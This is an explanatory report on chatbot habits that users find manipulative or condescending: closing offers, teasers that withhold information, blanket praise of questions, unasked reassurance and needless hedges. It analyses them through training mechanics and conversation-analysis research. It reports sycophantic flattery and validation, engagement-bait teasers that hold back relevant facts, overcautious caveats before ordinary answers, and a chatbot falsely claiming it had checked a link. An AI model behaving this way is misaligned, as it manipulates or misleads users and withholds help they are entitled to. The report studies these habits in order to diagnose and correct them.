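# Chatbot offers, praise and hedges that users find manipulative or condescending: how to diagnose, measure and change them

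## The habits people complain about, and the terms needed to study them

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Their makers train them to be helpful, and the training leaves habits that recur whatever the subject. They offer more help at the end of an answer, praise the question, comfort people who did not ask for comfort, and surround plain answers with warnings. Many users dislike these habits and describe them in moral terms, as bait, flattery or talking down. Companies have changed products in response. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) admitted that the previous model's tone could feel "cringe" and presented the new model partly as a fix.

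Anyone who wants to correct such a habit, or judge whether someone else has, needs to describe it more exactly than the complaints do. The terms come from machine learning, which explains how a habit gets into a model, and from conversation analysis, the study of how people organise talk turn by turn, which explains what the habit does to the person who has to answer it.

### Four habits

A closing offer is an offer of further help at the end of an answer. For example, a chatbot asked how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk might answer "six minutes", then ask whether the user would like three breakfast ideas that use soft eggs. The user can see what is on offer and can ignore it. Complaints are sharper about teasers, which are closing offers that hint at valuable information but withhold it. The chatbot might say that one common mistake ruins most soft-boiled eggs, then ask whether the user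 wants to hear it. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* reproduces a real teaser, shown to a user who had asked about a shaggy haircut called the wolf cut. The answer ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts" without naming the mistake. People call this bait, and the word fits teasers better than plain offers because a mistake that can ruin the haircut belonged in the answer.

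Plain offers have their uses. The user may not know what else the chatbot can do, or the chatbot may have had to guess at what they meant. OpenAI (2025), in its Model Spec, the published standard for how its models should behave, gives a sample answer to a question about colleges in Rochester. The assistant lists those in Rochester, New York, and closes by inviting the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. For the price of one sentence, the user can put a wrong guess right. (The sample comes from the October 2025 version. OpenAI revised the document again on 18 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.)

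Praise of the question usually comes at the start of the answer. A user asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, and the reply calls this a great question that shows real scientific curiosity before explaining what happens to the starch. Users complain that this is flattery. A compliment given to every question carries no information about any of them, so TechRound advises business users to treat "what a great question" as tone-setting and not as feedback. Earned praise is informative, as when a beginner learns that they have stumbled on a point that specialists argue about. Even the companies' own documents don't make clear which praise is acceptable. OpenAI writes in the Model Spec that the assistant exists to help users, not to flatter them, yet two of its approved sample answers open with "Good question!" and "It's a good question!"

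Unasked reassurance is comfort about a worry or fault the user never mentioned. For example, a user asks how many hours people in their forties usually sleep, and the chatbot begins by telling the user that they are not failing and that nothing is wrong with them. Some users call this negging, dating slang for a slight disguised as a compliment or comfort, which lowers the hearer's confidence. Denying a fault that nobody mentioned can suggest that the user has it. In an example OpenAI published, a user asked why they could not find love in San Francisco, and the older model, GPT‑5.2 Instant, opened with "you're not broken, and it's not just you". Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* describes users who felt "infantilized" because the chatbot assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information.

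OpenAI said that the newer model went straight into its answer without the offending statement. But the first sentence of that answer still assured the user that people who struggle with dating there usually have nothing wrong with them. The habit therefore has to be defined by what the model is doing, such as reassuring the user, rather than by a list of banned phrases. Doing the same thing can be kind when the user has given cause for it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how its model should act, gives the example of a user who mentions that they must fix some code or lose their job. Anthropic writes that Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

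Hedges and caveats often appear together. A hedge is wording that weakens a claim, such as "may" or "it seems", while a caveat is an added warning, limit or disclaimer. For example, a user asks whether they can freeze cooked rice, and the chatbot replies that this may generally be possible in many cases and recommends consulting a food-safety professional first. Users complain of being talked down to because such a reply treats an adult who runs a kitchen as someone who cannot safely hear "yes". In OpenAI's example, a user wants help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery, and GPT‑5.2 Instant begins with what it will not calculate before it gets to the physics.

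Hedging has the clearest justification of the four habits, because models do get things wrong. The rule of thumb in OpenAI's Model Spec is to communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The Model Spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, hedging improves a wrong answer but worsens a right one, so it is worth doing only where the model has a real chance of being wrong and knowing this would change what the user does. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The approved response is yes, of course, while the rejected one calls it a complex question with many perspectives.

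### How an assistant is made

A language model has no particular tendency to praise people's questions until it is trained to act as an assistant. Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to predict the next piece of each passage. Anthropic's video *How AI gets its character* calls the result a "document completer". Given a question, such a model may continue with four more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

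All the training after that is fine-tuning, which turns the document completer into an assistant. (Some writers use the word for only one part of this stage, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls the whole stage "post-training".) Fine-tuning commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI describes its examples as ideal responses written by people or by existing models. If many of the examples end with an offer, the model learns to end with an offer, whether or not anyone intended to teach that.

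A model trained by imitation learns only what the examples contain, so developers also collect comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, a judgement called a rater preference. Developers use many thousands of these preferences to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. In the usual design, the difference between two answers' scores corresponds to the probability that a rater would choose the higher-scoring one.

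The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant answers a large number of requests, the reward model and other signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI lists several qualities that its signals are meant to measure, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weight of the signals affects how the trained model behaves. This process can turn a slight preference among raters into a habit of the model. If raters favour the warmer of two answers slightly more often than not, the reward model may learn to give warmth a small bonus everywhere. Reinforcement learning then makes warm answers more likely on every request, including those where no rater would have wanted warmth.

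A chatbot's manner depends on its training and also on its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before each conversation and that users normally do not see. Editing a system prompt takes minutes and can change every answer at once.

### What the model does, how users take it, and what anyone intended

Users complain of sycophancy, condescension and negging, which are different faults. Sycophancy is flattering or agreeing with the user more than the facts or good judgement support. It can occur without a compliment. When OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn an update to its model GPT‑4o in April 2025, it described answers that validated doubts and fuelled anger as well as answers that flattered. Condescension is treating the user as less able, informed or stable than they have given reason to think. Negging is saying something that sounds kind but has the effect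 of condescension. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its constitution, where it calls flattery and manipulation corrosive, and paternalism and moralizing disrespectful.

Manipulation is the most serious of these words and the hardest to apply. It ordinarily means influencing people by getting around their judgement, for example by playing on a fear or hiding a fact, instead of giving them reasons. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and lists psychological manipulation and concealing relevant facts among the ways of steering. A teaser conceals a relevant fact for at least one turn, but nobody can tell from the teaser alone whether it serves an agenda, or whose.

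It helps to separate behaviour, experience and intent, because each needs different evidence. Behaviour is what the model does, which transcripts show. Experience is how a user takes it. Complaint threads are some evidence of experience, but only from people annoyed enough to post, and the user's next message is often better evidence. A user's experience doesn't always match the behaviour. Users may enjoy unearned praise even though it is flattery, or resent a warning they may have needed about mixing two medicines.

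Intent is whether anyone meant the effect, and outsiders tend to infer it from the output. MediaCat, for example, wrote that the teasers of March 2026 were meant to increase engagement. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a post from the same month, examined part of the matter by giving several GPT‑5 models, with no system prompt, a question about raking a yard that had often drawn teasers from ChatGPT. None of the 450 answers contained a teaser. Nor did any of the 864 answers that eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave to a general set of test questions, although the share of answers with plain offers of extra work ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 70.6% for GPT‑5.4 mini. The post also reports that the teasers seemed to have arrived in several models at once on the ChatGPT website, and that attempts to produce one no longer worked by 17 March.

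The author concludes that a change to the system prompt probably caused the teasers, and caused them unexpectedly. The results support the system prompt as a cause well, though the author acknowledges that training may also have contributed by leaving the models easy to push into writing teasers. The results don't show that the effect was unexpected, because experiments on a model's answers can't reveal what the people who edited its instructions intended.

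Some habits also fall between a deliberate trick and a pure accident. A company may choose a training signal for sound reasons, such as users' thumbs-up ratings, and find that it also rewards flattery. Fortune thought GPT‑4o's flattery was likely a result of OpenAI optimising for engagement, while OpenAI said the effects were not intended. Both accounts could be true. The motive matters less than the mechanism to someone trying to fix the habit, but it matters a great deal to a user deciding whether to trust the company.

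### Turns, pairs and the two meanings of "preference"

Conversation analysts study recordings of real talk to work out what each turn does. A turn is one speaker's contribution before another takes over; with a chatbot, it is a single message. Many turns come in adjacency pairs, two linked turns in which the first creates an expectation of a certain kind of response. A greeting calls for a greeting, a question for an answer, and an offer for an acceptance or a refusal. If the second turn does not come, people notice and look for a reason.

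The possible second parts are seldom equal. *Preference Organization* (Pillet-Shore, 2017) illustrates this with two recorded invitations between the same two women. In one, Bella asks Ann why she doesn't come and see her sometime. Ann says she would like to, starting before Bella has finished. In the other, Bella invites Ann over for coffee that morning. Ann breathes in, laughs, says "well", and tells Bella how sweet the idea is before saying that she doesn't think she can make it. She then explains that she is running an advertisement in the paper and has to stay near the phone.

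The acceptance is quick and bare. The refusal comes late, begins with thanks, is softened by "I don't think", and gives a reason that presents Ann as unable to come rather than unwilling. These features recur across speakers and many kinds of exchange. Conversation analysts call the pattern preference: talk is organised to favour one type of response over another, whatever the speakers privately want. Ann may have dreaded the garden and wanted the coffee. Her refusal is still a dispreferred response, meaning one that the invitation is not designed to get. The delay gives Bella time to see a refusal coming and improve the invitation or withdraw it. People also notice when a response breaks the pattern. A fast, bare refusal can sound rude, and an acceptance after a pause can sound reluctant.

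Pillet-Shore lists offering something of value and praising the other person among the actions that people initiate early and without apology, and unsolicited advice among those they tend to delay, soften or explain. Chatbots' closing offers and compliments therefore resemble actions that are welcome in human conversation, which may partly explain why they look harmless to the people who write and rate training examples. An unrequested caveat often amounts to unsolicited advice, yet chatbots frequently open with one.

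The framework is already used to test chatbots. *NC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests of conversational competence, includes one on whether a model can recognise that a sequence of turns is possibly complete and that the conversation is ready to move on. A closing offer instead opens a new pair just when the old one has finished, and leaves the user to supply the second part.

In machine learning, a "preference" is instead a recorded judgement that one answer is better than another. The two senses can conflict. If a user asks whether a flawed business plan is good, disagreement is the dispreferred response, but a careful rater will prefer it. The senses are also easy to confuse because researchers now study both in the same data. *Amulet* (2025) compares chosen and rejected answers by dialogue act, meaning what an answer does, such as informing or asking. In three of the four datasets, most pairs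 of answers differed in their dialogue acts (77%, 77% and 60%), while in the fourth, 64% of pairs had the same ones. The chosen answer also satisfied more conversational maxims, such as being relevant and giving the right amount of information, in about 80% of pairs. The dialogue-act figures measure only how often the answers differed, not whether raters chose an answer for that reason.

From here on, "structural preference" means the way talk favours one type of response, as in conversation analysis. "Rater preference" means a judgement between answers that developers use as training data, as in machine learning. Plain words such as "want" and "like" refer to what a user would like, which is distinct from both.

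Once the terms are defined, work on a habit can proceed in steps. The analyst collects real exchanges, including some in which the habit did no harm, and diagnoses what the move does at that point in the conversation. The analyst then traces the habit to a stage of training or to the system prompt, since the remedies differ. The next step is to measure how often the habit occurs and how often it is misplaced. Among occasions that don't call for a move, the misplacement rate is the share on which the model makes it anyway. Frequency alone is not enough, because a model that adds warnings to a third of its answers may be doing well if a third of its users ask about medicines. Tests with users then show whether people feel manipulated or talked down to. Finally, the developer changes the model and uses the same measures to check that the habit has gone where it was misplaced and remains where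 it was useful.

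## Collecting exchanges and analysing them turn by turn

Complaints about chatbots usually come with a screenshot of one answer. The screenshot shows how the chatbot worded an offer, praise or a hedge, but rarely what the user had asked, whether the chatbot had already done the same thing repeatedly, or what the user wrote back. Conversation analysts work from whole conversations, collecting every instance they can find of a move such as an offer and reading what came before and after each one.

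### Where the conversations come from

The best-known public log is WildChat, which the Allen Institute for AI built by offering free, anonymous access to OpenAI's GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4. Visitors had to agree to data collection every time they started a chat, according to Erdal's (2025) master's thesis at Radboud University, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*. The first release holds 990,372 conversations from April 2023 to April 2024, and a larger one runs to July 2025. LMSYS-Chat-1M is similar in size to the first WildChat release and comes from websites where people try out and compare models. *ShareChat* (2025) gathered conversations that people had published through the share links of five chatbots. In the version that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined, 94,086 of the 129,584 conversations came from ChatGPT and only 911 from Claude. Researchers can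 also recruit people and record their chats, and companies have their own logs.

| Source | Consent | Which conversations get in | What the analyst cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in research logs (WildChat) | Given at every new chat | Those of people who found a free research page | Who the user was; how the commercial product would have answered |
| Model-comparison sites (LMSYS-Chat-1M) | Given by accepting the site's terms | Many trials and test questions | What the same people ask when they need an answer |
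| Shared links | The user published the conversation, perhaps without expecting research | Those that somebody thought worth showing | Everything nobody shared |
| Recruited participants | Given for the study | Those of volunteers who know that researchers will read them | How people behave unobserved |
| Company logs | Depends on the product's terms and settings | Nearly all use of the product | Little, for the company; outsiders usually get no access |

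WildChat collected its conversations through a research page, so they ran without the system prompt of the ChatGPT website. A habit that comes from that prompt, as the teasers of March 2026 probably did, would not appear in WildChat. The larger WildChat release also stops in July 2025, and *ShareChat* in October 2025, so both end before those teasers. Anyone studying the current habits of a chatbot product will probably have to collect new conversations.

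The source of the transcripts can also change the result. Okada (2024), in *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*, a University of Washington thesis, collected 58 transcripts from 45 non-experts. Okada looked for ways users explore what a chatbot can do, such as quizzing it on something they already know. At least one of these appeared in 72% of the conversations, but in only 21% of a small sample from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors rank models' answers. Okada interprets this as a sign that non-experts explore more. Length may also have contributed, because Okada's conversations averaged more than ten turns and most on comparison sites are much shorter. Okada's participants also chose which transcripts to share, and highly educated people were over-represented among the participants.

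Shared links raise a doubt about consent, because someone who sent a link to a friend has not necessarily agreed to appear in a dataset. The interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) covered whether ChatGPT users knew that anyone with a link could read the conversation and continue it.

Researchers can avoid that problem by setting the task themselves. In *Human- versus artificial intelligence-delivered roleplay tasks for assessing interactional competence*, Eguchi, Takizawa and colleagues (2025) had 75 university students in Japan role-play with human tutors and with an AI agent. This design lets researchers compare the two partners directly, but students role-playing a request don't need what they ask for, and may tolerate moves that would annoy a real customer.

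### Building a collection

Erdal's thesis shows how much filtering a collection needs. Erdal wanted conversations in which a user kept challenging an error, which takes at least six turns. That minimum alone cut WildChat from 990,372 conversations to 259,562. Keeping only English conversations with no computer code and little toxic content left 97,729. A study of closing offers would instead need to keep two-turn conversations, because a user leaving after getting the answer is one of the outcomes that matter.

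Erdal then searched for users' turns that began with words such as "no" or "actually", or had a word such as "wrong" in the first sentence. The search returned 13,055 turns, and reading a random selection of them produced four usable conversations. Erdal came across a fifth while browsing, and noticed that the chatbots tended to apologise once a user had challenged them. A second search, for two apologies in a row from the chatbot, returned 161 sequences and added 19 usable conversations. It worked better because it targeted the chatbot's response to a challenge, so Erdal didn't have to guess how users would word one.

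The same method works for chatbots' habits. Searching users' turns for "just answer" or "stop saying" can find moves that nobody had thought to list, while searching for "great question" finds only praise in those words. Because searching for complaints finds only moves that annoyed someone, the analyst should also read a random sample of conversations in full to find instances that passed without complaint.

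For each instance, the analyst notes the exact wording, where it falls in the answer and in the conversation, what the user had said up to then, and what the user did next. The position within the answer is noted separately because, as Okada observed, one chatbot turn often performs several actions. Okada developed categories in three passes, first taking free notes, then listing everything that happened in a subset of conversations, and finally applying a fixed set of categories to all of them. Conversation analysts also hold data sessions, in which several people go through a short stretch of conversation together and argue about what each turn is doing. Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) took every excerpt they published in *Everything Counts* through at least three such sessions. Counting should wait until a second person can apply the categories and get much the same result.

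The next step is to examine the cases that do not fit the pattern, which conversation analysts call deviant cases. Analysts use them to check whether they have described the pattern correctly. Chatbots in Erdal's collection usually apologised after making an error, and a deviant case showed that the apology depends on the user pointing out the error. A user wanted a paragraph on Nancy B., a Canadian patient who won the right to have her treatment withdrawn, and the chatbot wrongly wrote that her parents had opposed her decision. The user asked for a version that did not mention the family, without saying that the chatbot had made an error. The chatbot complied without apologising, though it had apologised when the same user told it outright that it was wrong. In a collection of unasked reassurance, the deviant cases might be worried-sounding questions that got a plain answer, and comparing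 them with the rest could show which words trigger the reassurance.

Instances from the same conversation are not independent. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) examined 322 emotional-support conversations with GPT‑3.5, GPT‑4 and Llama 2. When a model used a tactic in one turn, it used it again in the next turn 50% to 56% of the time, about twice the rate for human supporters. Forty compliments from four conversations may therefore provide little more information than four compliments would. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole conversations, not single turns, to estimate the uncertainty of its comparisons. Repetition is also a reason to keep conversations whole, since a user may accept the first compliment but resent the sixth.

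### Reading the next turn

Next-turn evidence is what a person's reply shows about how they understood the previous turn. One WildChat user noticed that the chatbot had given the wrong catalogue number for the asteroid Perdix, and asked if it should be 8758. The chatbot apologised, agreed, and went on describing the asteroid. The user then wrote "why did you say 11195? did you hallucinate?", which shows that they were still waiting for an explanation. Without that reply, an analyst might have called the correction successful.

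Chatbot conversations often end after one answer, leaving no next user turn to analyse. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, report that exchanges of one message and one answer make up over 60% of the conversations in WildChat and 67% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Between people, silence after an offer means something because the person who made the offer is waiting for a reply, but nobody is waiting in a chat window. A user who ignores a chatbot's closing offer may be satisfied or irritated, or may not have read that far. Klowait and Erofeeva (2026), in *Nonhuman situational enmeshments*, analysed video of people using ChatGPT and found that they sometimes treated it as a conversational partner and sometimes as a static document, which people don't normally reply to.

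The user who asked about the Nancy B. case had first asked about it in an earlier conversation, received two wrong answers, and left without comment. Twenty-nine seconds later, a new chat began from the same internet address with the same request. Anyone who read only the first conversation could have mistaken the user's silence for satisfaction.

Jin and colleagues measured how much users leave unsaid. They recruited 1,058 people to chat with one of 20 models about tasks of their own and to note privately what they thought of the answers. The notes contained 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, but the users' messages in the same conversations contained only 450. Users mostly kept building on the task regardless of what they thought of the answer, so continuing is poor evidence of approval. The researchers also had three leading models infer users' reactions from the conversation, including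 the user's next message where there was one. The inferred reactions averaged 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real notes. The researchers acknowledge that writing down a reaction may sharpen it, so users who aren't asked to take notes may feel less dissatisfaction than these notes suggest.

A complaint in the next turn is good evidence that a move went wrong with that user. Silence is weak evidence of anything, so the analyst should record it as "no response" rather than as acceptance. Even acceptance doesn't show that the user welcomed the move, because a user who says yes to a teaser wants the information but may well have wanted it in the original answer.

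### What typed chat leaves out

Conversation analysts developed their methods on recorded speech, where timing and voice provide much of the evidence, such as Ann's intake of breath before she turned down Bella's coffee. Typed chat has no intonation, and the two sides cannot talk over each other. Some logs include times, but these don't measure hesitation. WildChat records only when the chatbot finished each answer, so the 53 seconds between its first two answers about Perdix include the time the user took to read and type and the time the chatbot took to write the second answer. In *ShareChat*, only the ChatGPT and Grok conversations have a time for each turn.

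Written exchanges still preserve sequence, position and wording, which can show a good deal, including a user's loss of patience. In another of Erdal's cases, a user asked for a link to a laptop maker's support page and got three broken ones. After the first, the user quoted the error message and added "I think that link is wrong". After the second, they wrote "It is wrong again" and suggested trying the Japanese site. After the third, they told the chatbot that they would have to find the page themselves. The user softened the first report with "I think", as people typically do in a dispreferred response. They dropped the softener in the second message and stopped trying to get the link fixed in the third.

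Studying voice assistants requires audio recordings because timing matters in spoken exchanges. The ChatGPT voice mode that Rudaz and colleagues studied in 2025 appeared to treat a short silence as the end of the user's turn, and such systems can take an "uh huh" as a cue to speak. A text transcript would show the chatbot's repeated interruptions but not the pauses that triggered them.

### What studies of human–chatbot talk have found

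Conversation analysts were slow to study language models. Erdal cites a 2024 review of more than fifty studies of AI in use. Only two dealt with chatbots, and neither chatbot was built on a language model. In *Conversation analysis for artificial intelligence*, Waring and Lee (2026) summarise the findings and methods of newer studies and work through an analysis of their own. They also discuss the difficulties of applying the method to AI, so newcomers could start with their paper.

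Much of the work studies exchanges that go wrong, and in these the human usually does most to put things right. In *Performance without understanding*, Pütz and Esposito (2024) studied repair, the ways people fix a misunderstanding. They tested GPT‑3.5 with three invented exchanges, some in several versions. In one, they wrote that they had dropped a violin on a bottle "and it broke", and the chatbot took "it" to mean the violin. When they objected that they had meant the bottle, the chatbot apologised and got the story right. When they said only that "the other thing" had broken, it apologised but described somebody dropping a bottle, which had not happened. When they mentioned pieces of glass without objecting, it switched to the bottle without acknowledging the mistake.

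Pütz and Esposito conclude that such repairs succeed by accident and that users have to supervise them. Three invented exchanges with a long-outdated model are weak support for a general claim about chatbots. But their observation that the chatbot admits a mistake only after the user points it out also fits the unstaged Nancy B. conversation.

Erdal closely analysed the six of the 24 conversations that seemed most revealing, so they show what can happen but not how often. Some users supplied the correct fact or asked something they already knew as a test. Others suggested a cause for the error or just complained. The chatbots tended to reply in the same terms as the user. After the third broken link, for example, the chatbot suggested that the address might have changed since it last checked, although it had never checked. Users tired of flattery or teasers sometimes ask the chatbot why it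 produces them. Its explanation may sound just as plausible, but it is not evidence of the cause.

Rudaz and colleagues compared 100 recordings from 2022 of museum visitors talking with Pepper, a robot that ran on hand-written rules, with 11 from 2025 of people using ChatGPT's voice mode during activities such as playing cards. The paper analyses three excerpts in detail. With both machines, people adjusted how they talked because anything they said might trigger a response. A pair of museum visitors communicated in ways the robot could not detect, and a first-time user of the voice mode gradually dropped the habits of ordinary conversation. ChatGPT composed far better answers than Pepper, but both relied on silence to decide when to speak, so people had the same problem with both. A more capable model may therefore keep an irritating habit if the habit comes from a part of the system that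 has not changed.

These studies cover how users handle errors, interruptions and uncertainty about what the machine can do, but they do not establish how people react to a chatbot's compliments or offers.

### Whether the method fits a machine

Next-turn evidence works between people because each turn shows how its speaker understood the previous one. Critics can object that a language model only generates likely text and so has no understanding to show. Pütz and Esposito argue that chatbots take part in communication without understanding it, but they used conversation analysis to make that argument.

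The evidence about how a move comes across is in the user's turns. In the 1960s, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel showed how little the other side needs to contribute for people to find meaning in a conversation. As Erdal recounts, his participants put yes-or-no questions about personal matters to someone they believed was testing a new form of psychotherapy. The answers were random, but participants treated them as real and often reported that they understood what the therapist had meant. Garfinkel thought they were making sense of the answers as people do in any conversation, not that they were deluded, and this sense-making was what he wanted to study. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, in *Large language models in everyday life*, call the spread of language models possibly the greatest natural experiment of this kind since Garfinkel's. A user can likewise find a chatbot's reassurance condescending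 whether or not the model has any attitude towards them.

The objection does hold for the chatbot's side of the exchange. When a person apologises after a correction, the apology is some evidence that they have understood it. Pütz and Esposito asked GPT‑3.5 whether 9791 is a prime number, and it wrongly said no. They then asked twice whether it was sure. Each time it apologised and reversed its answer, so it ended with its original wrong answer, and its apologies showed only that it had registered a challenge.

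Rudaz and colleagues make a related distinction between norms and regularities. People hold each other to the rules of conversation, whereas a model trained on conversations can reproduce the resulting patterns without holding anyone to those rules. If a chatbot's refusal has the same form as Ann's, an analyst can use conversation analysis to describe that form and show how users respond to it. To explain why the model refuses that way, the analyst has to look at the training and the system prompt.

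## Diagnosing offers at the end of an answer

A closing offer is worded as help, but people who complain about one are claiming that it does something else. Conversation analysts have spent decades studying what prompts people to make offers, how they word them and what happens when the offers are unwanted. Their findings provide a specific basis for comparison with a chatbot's offers, but the comparison needs care because the people they recorded could hear or see each other and expected a reply.

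### What prompts an offer, and how people word it

People often get help without asking for it. In *Recruitment*, Kendrick and Drew (2016) used about 300 cases from video recordings of friends, relatives and colleagues to arrange the ways of getting help from most to least explicit. A person can ask outright, report a difficulty, let out a cry or just visibly struggle. In one recording, Travis tries to sign a form on his knee and says "oh god". Kevin looks over, holds out a stack of papers to lean on and says "you want that". Travis declines and says he'll cope. Sometimes the helper acts before any trouble appears. When Becky gets up from a board game to answer her phone, Shannon slides her own chair out of the way before Becky reaches it.

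A request obliges the other person to respond to it, whereas a groan or a struggle only gives them an opportunity to help. A user's question to a chatbot is a request, and the answer deals with it. A closing offer then guesses at a further need, much as Shannon did. Her guess was safe because Becky was on her feet and the chair was in her path. A good closing offer needs similar support from the conversation. Someone who asks for a packing list for a week in Iceland will have to pack, so an offer to cut the list down to hand luggage follows from what they are doing. An offer to explain Iceland's volcanoes follows only from the word "Iceland". (Kendrick and Drew studied practical help between people in the same place, so extending their findings to typed information is an analogy.)

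An offer is not odd just because it comes at the end. *The putative preference for offers over requests* (Kendrick and Drew, 2014) plotted when 58 offers and 39 requests occurred in British and American phone calls. Requests were most common near the start, where callers explain why they are calling, and offers were most common near the end.

The same paper disputes a view that Pillet-Shore accepts, that conversation favours offers over requests. Some of the offers were as hesitant as any request. Leslie, for example, phones a woman whose husband has lost his job to offer the address of some friends who find people work in the printing trade. Before making the offer, she says she hopes the woman doesn't mind the call and explains at length. Her caution is reasonable, since an offer can leave the other person owing a favour and imply that they need help. Users don't expect to owe a chatbot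 a favour, but its offers of help can still imply that they need it. A user who has just read an explanation of compound interest may dislike an offer to put it more simply, because it can suggest that they didn't understand.

The wording of an offer also depends on where the need came from. Curl (2006), in *Offers of assistance*, found three patterns in phone calls:

- People who had rung in order to make an offer used "if", as Leslie did when she said "if your husband would like their address".
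- People who picked up on a difficulty from earlier in the call used "do you want me to".
- People whose partner had just stated a problem never used "do you want". When Emma says she doesn't know how to get Barbara to the bus depot, Lottie tells her "I'll take her in Sunday".

Speakers sometimes corrected themselves in mid-sentence to keep to these patterns, which suggests that they treated them as rules and not just habits.

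Hofstetter and Stokoe (2015), in *Offers of assistance in politician-constituent interaction*, explain that offers based on earlier talk typically come as a call is closing. A chatbot's closing offer comes at the same point, so "Would you like me to...?" is close to what a person would say there. But the patterns vary with the setting. Hofstetter and Stokoe examined 250 offers from 80 conversations at the office of a British Member of Parliament, where people arrived with a problem and stated it. Under Curl's pattern, "do you want me to" should not follow a stated problem, yet the MP and the staff regularly worded their first offers that way. Hofstetter and Stokoe point out that the visitors did not know what an MP could do for them and learned a little about it from each offer. Many chatbot users also don't know what a chatbot can do for them.

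### Who is doing whom a favour

An offer presents the speaker as doing the hearer a favour. In *Benefactors and Beneficiaries*, Clayman and Heritage (2014) distinguish this presentation from who actually bears the burden and who benefits. They borrow an example from the linguist Susan Ervin-Tripp, in which a small child sees someone cutting carrots with a large knife and asks "Can I help?" The question is an offer if the child slices well, but otherwise it is a request for permission, because the child wants to do it more than the adult wants the help.

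When the presentation and the facts conflict, hearers tend to go by the facts. At one family dinner, the father asks "You wanna pass down the string beans", as though passing them were a treat, and Tim says "No". In a phone call, Lottie asks her sister Emma, who doesn't drive, if she wants Lottie to come and take her to the beauty parlour. Emma has just done her own hair. Lottie then suggests the store, or Richard's, but Emma has already bought everything. Emma finally says that if Lottie wants *her* to go to the beauty parlour, she will. By then it is clear that Lottie wanted company, and they settle on lunch.

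*Subsequent versions of invitations, offers, requests, and proposals* (Davidson, 1984) studies repeated attempts like Lottie's. When an offer meets silence or a weak reply, the speaker can treat this as a possible refusal and make a new version that takes account of the hearer's reluctance. A chatbot cannot detect a silence, and it gets another turn only when the user writes again. If the user ignores its offer and asks something else, it may end the next answer with an offer on a new subject, and continue this way through the conversation. An offer may seem polite to someone who reads only that answer, even if the user has already ignored five others.

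Clayman and Heritage had only two cases of a request presented as an offer, so the resistance in both is suggestive at most. Hofstetter and Stokoe also object that the real burdens and benefits of an offer are often unclear. Their objection applies strongly to chatbots, where one more message may both help the user and raise the company's usage figures. An analyst can judge the user's gain from what the chatbot delivers when someone accepts, but can't see the company's gain in a transcript.

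### How conversations end, and what one word can do

Schegloff and Sacks (1973), in *Opening Up Closings*, showed that people ending a phone call have to arrange the ending together. One says "okay" or "well" and adds nothing, which gives the other a chance to bring up anything they haven't yet mentioned. If the other person also just says "okay", the two can exchange goodbyes. The moment before the end is therefore a natural place to check for unfinished business. A chatbot's closing offer differs from "okay" because it suggests a particular subject instead of leaving that choice to the other person.

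Patients often leave a doctor's visit without mentioning all their concerns, and a well-placed question can uncover many of them. For *Reducing Patients' Unmet Concerns in Primary Care* (2007), Heritage, Robinson and colleagues recruited 20 family doctors in California and Pennsylvania and 224 patients with acute problems. Before the visit, each patient listed what they wanted to discuss. Each doctor saw four patients as usual. The researchers then randomly assigned each doctor one of two questions to ask after the patient had explained the main problem: "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something else" in place of "anything else".

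In English, "any" goes naturally with an expected "no", as in "I haven't any", and "some" with an expected "yes". Among patients who had listed more than one concern, about 90% said yes when the question used "something" and about 53% when it used "anything". Compared with the usual visits, asking with "something" eliminated 78% of unmet concerns, while asking with "anything" had no statistically significant effect. Neither question made visits longer.

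The trial is good evidence that asking can reveal real needs and that a single word can influence the reply, but it is weaker support for the offers that chatbots make. The doctors asked near the start of the visit, when there was still time to act on the reply, and let the patient choose the subject. The lists also allowed the researchers to tell whether a concern existed before the doctor asked, and neither question increased the number of unlisted concerns that patients raised. Counting how many users accept a closing offer doesn't show whether they already wanted what was offered, because the offer itself can create the wish.

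### Three ways a chatbot words its offer

A yes-or-no question such as "Would you like me to...?" calls for an answer, and some users feel they owe one even though they can simply leave. PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (2026) calls these questions "annoying, manipulative, and even a tad stressful", and its columnist felt compelled to reply even if only to say no thanks. Asking for something different also meant extra typing, for example to turn down a ten-week meal plan before requesting a vinaigrette recipe.

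The question also narrows what the user is likely to say next. Hardy, Paranjape and Manning (2021), in *Effective Social Chatbot Strategies for Increasing User Initiative*, classify a yes or no to a chatbot's question as showing no initiative, because the user only picks between two options the chatbot has set. They found that replacing questions with statements made users' replies 23% longer on average in a chatbot that people talked to for entertainment through Amazon's Alexa devices. Longer replies do not prove that users were happier, and someone who wants a tax rule explained may not want to take the lead. Still, the result fits the columnist's complaint about having to steer the conversation back.

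An offer in this form reopens a finished exchange, but the answer before it usually includes everything the user asked for. A ten-week meal plan is a separate piece of work, and few people who ask one question about dinner would want the plan without being asked first.

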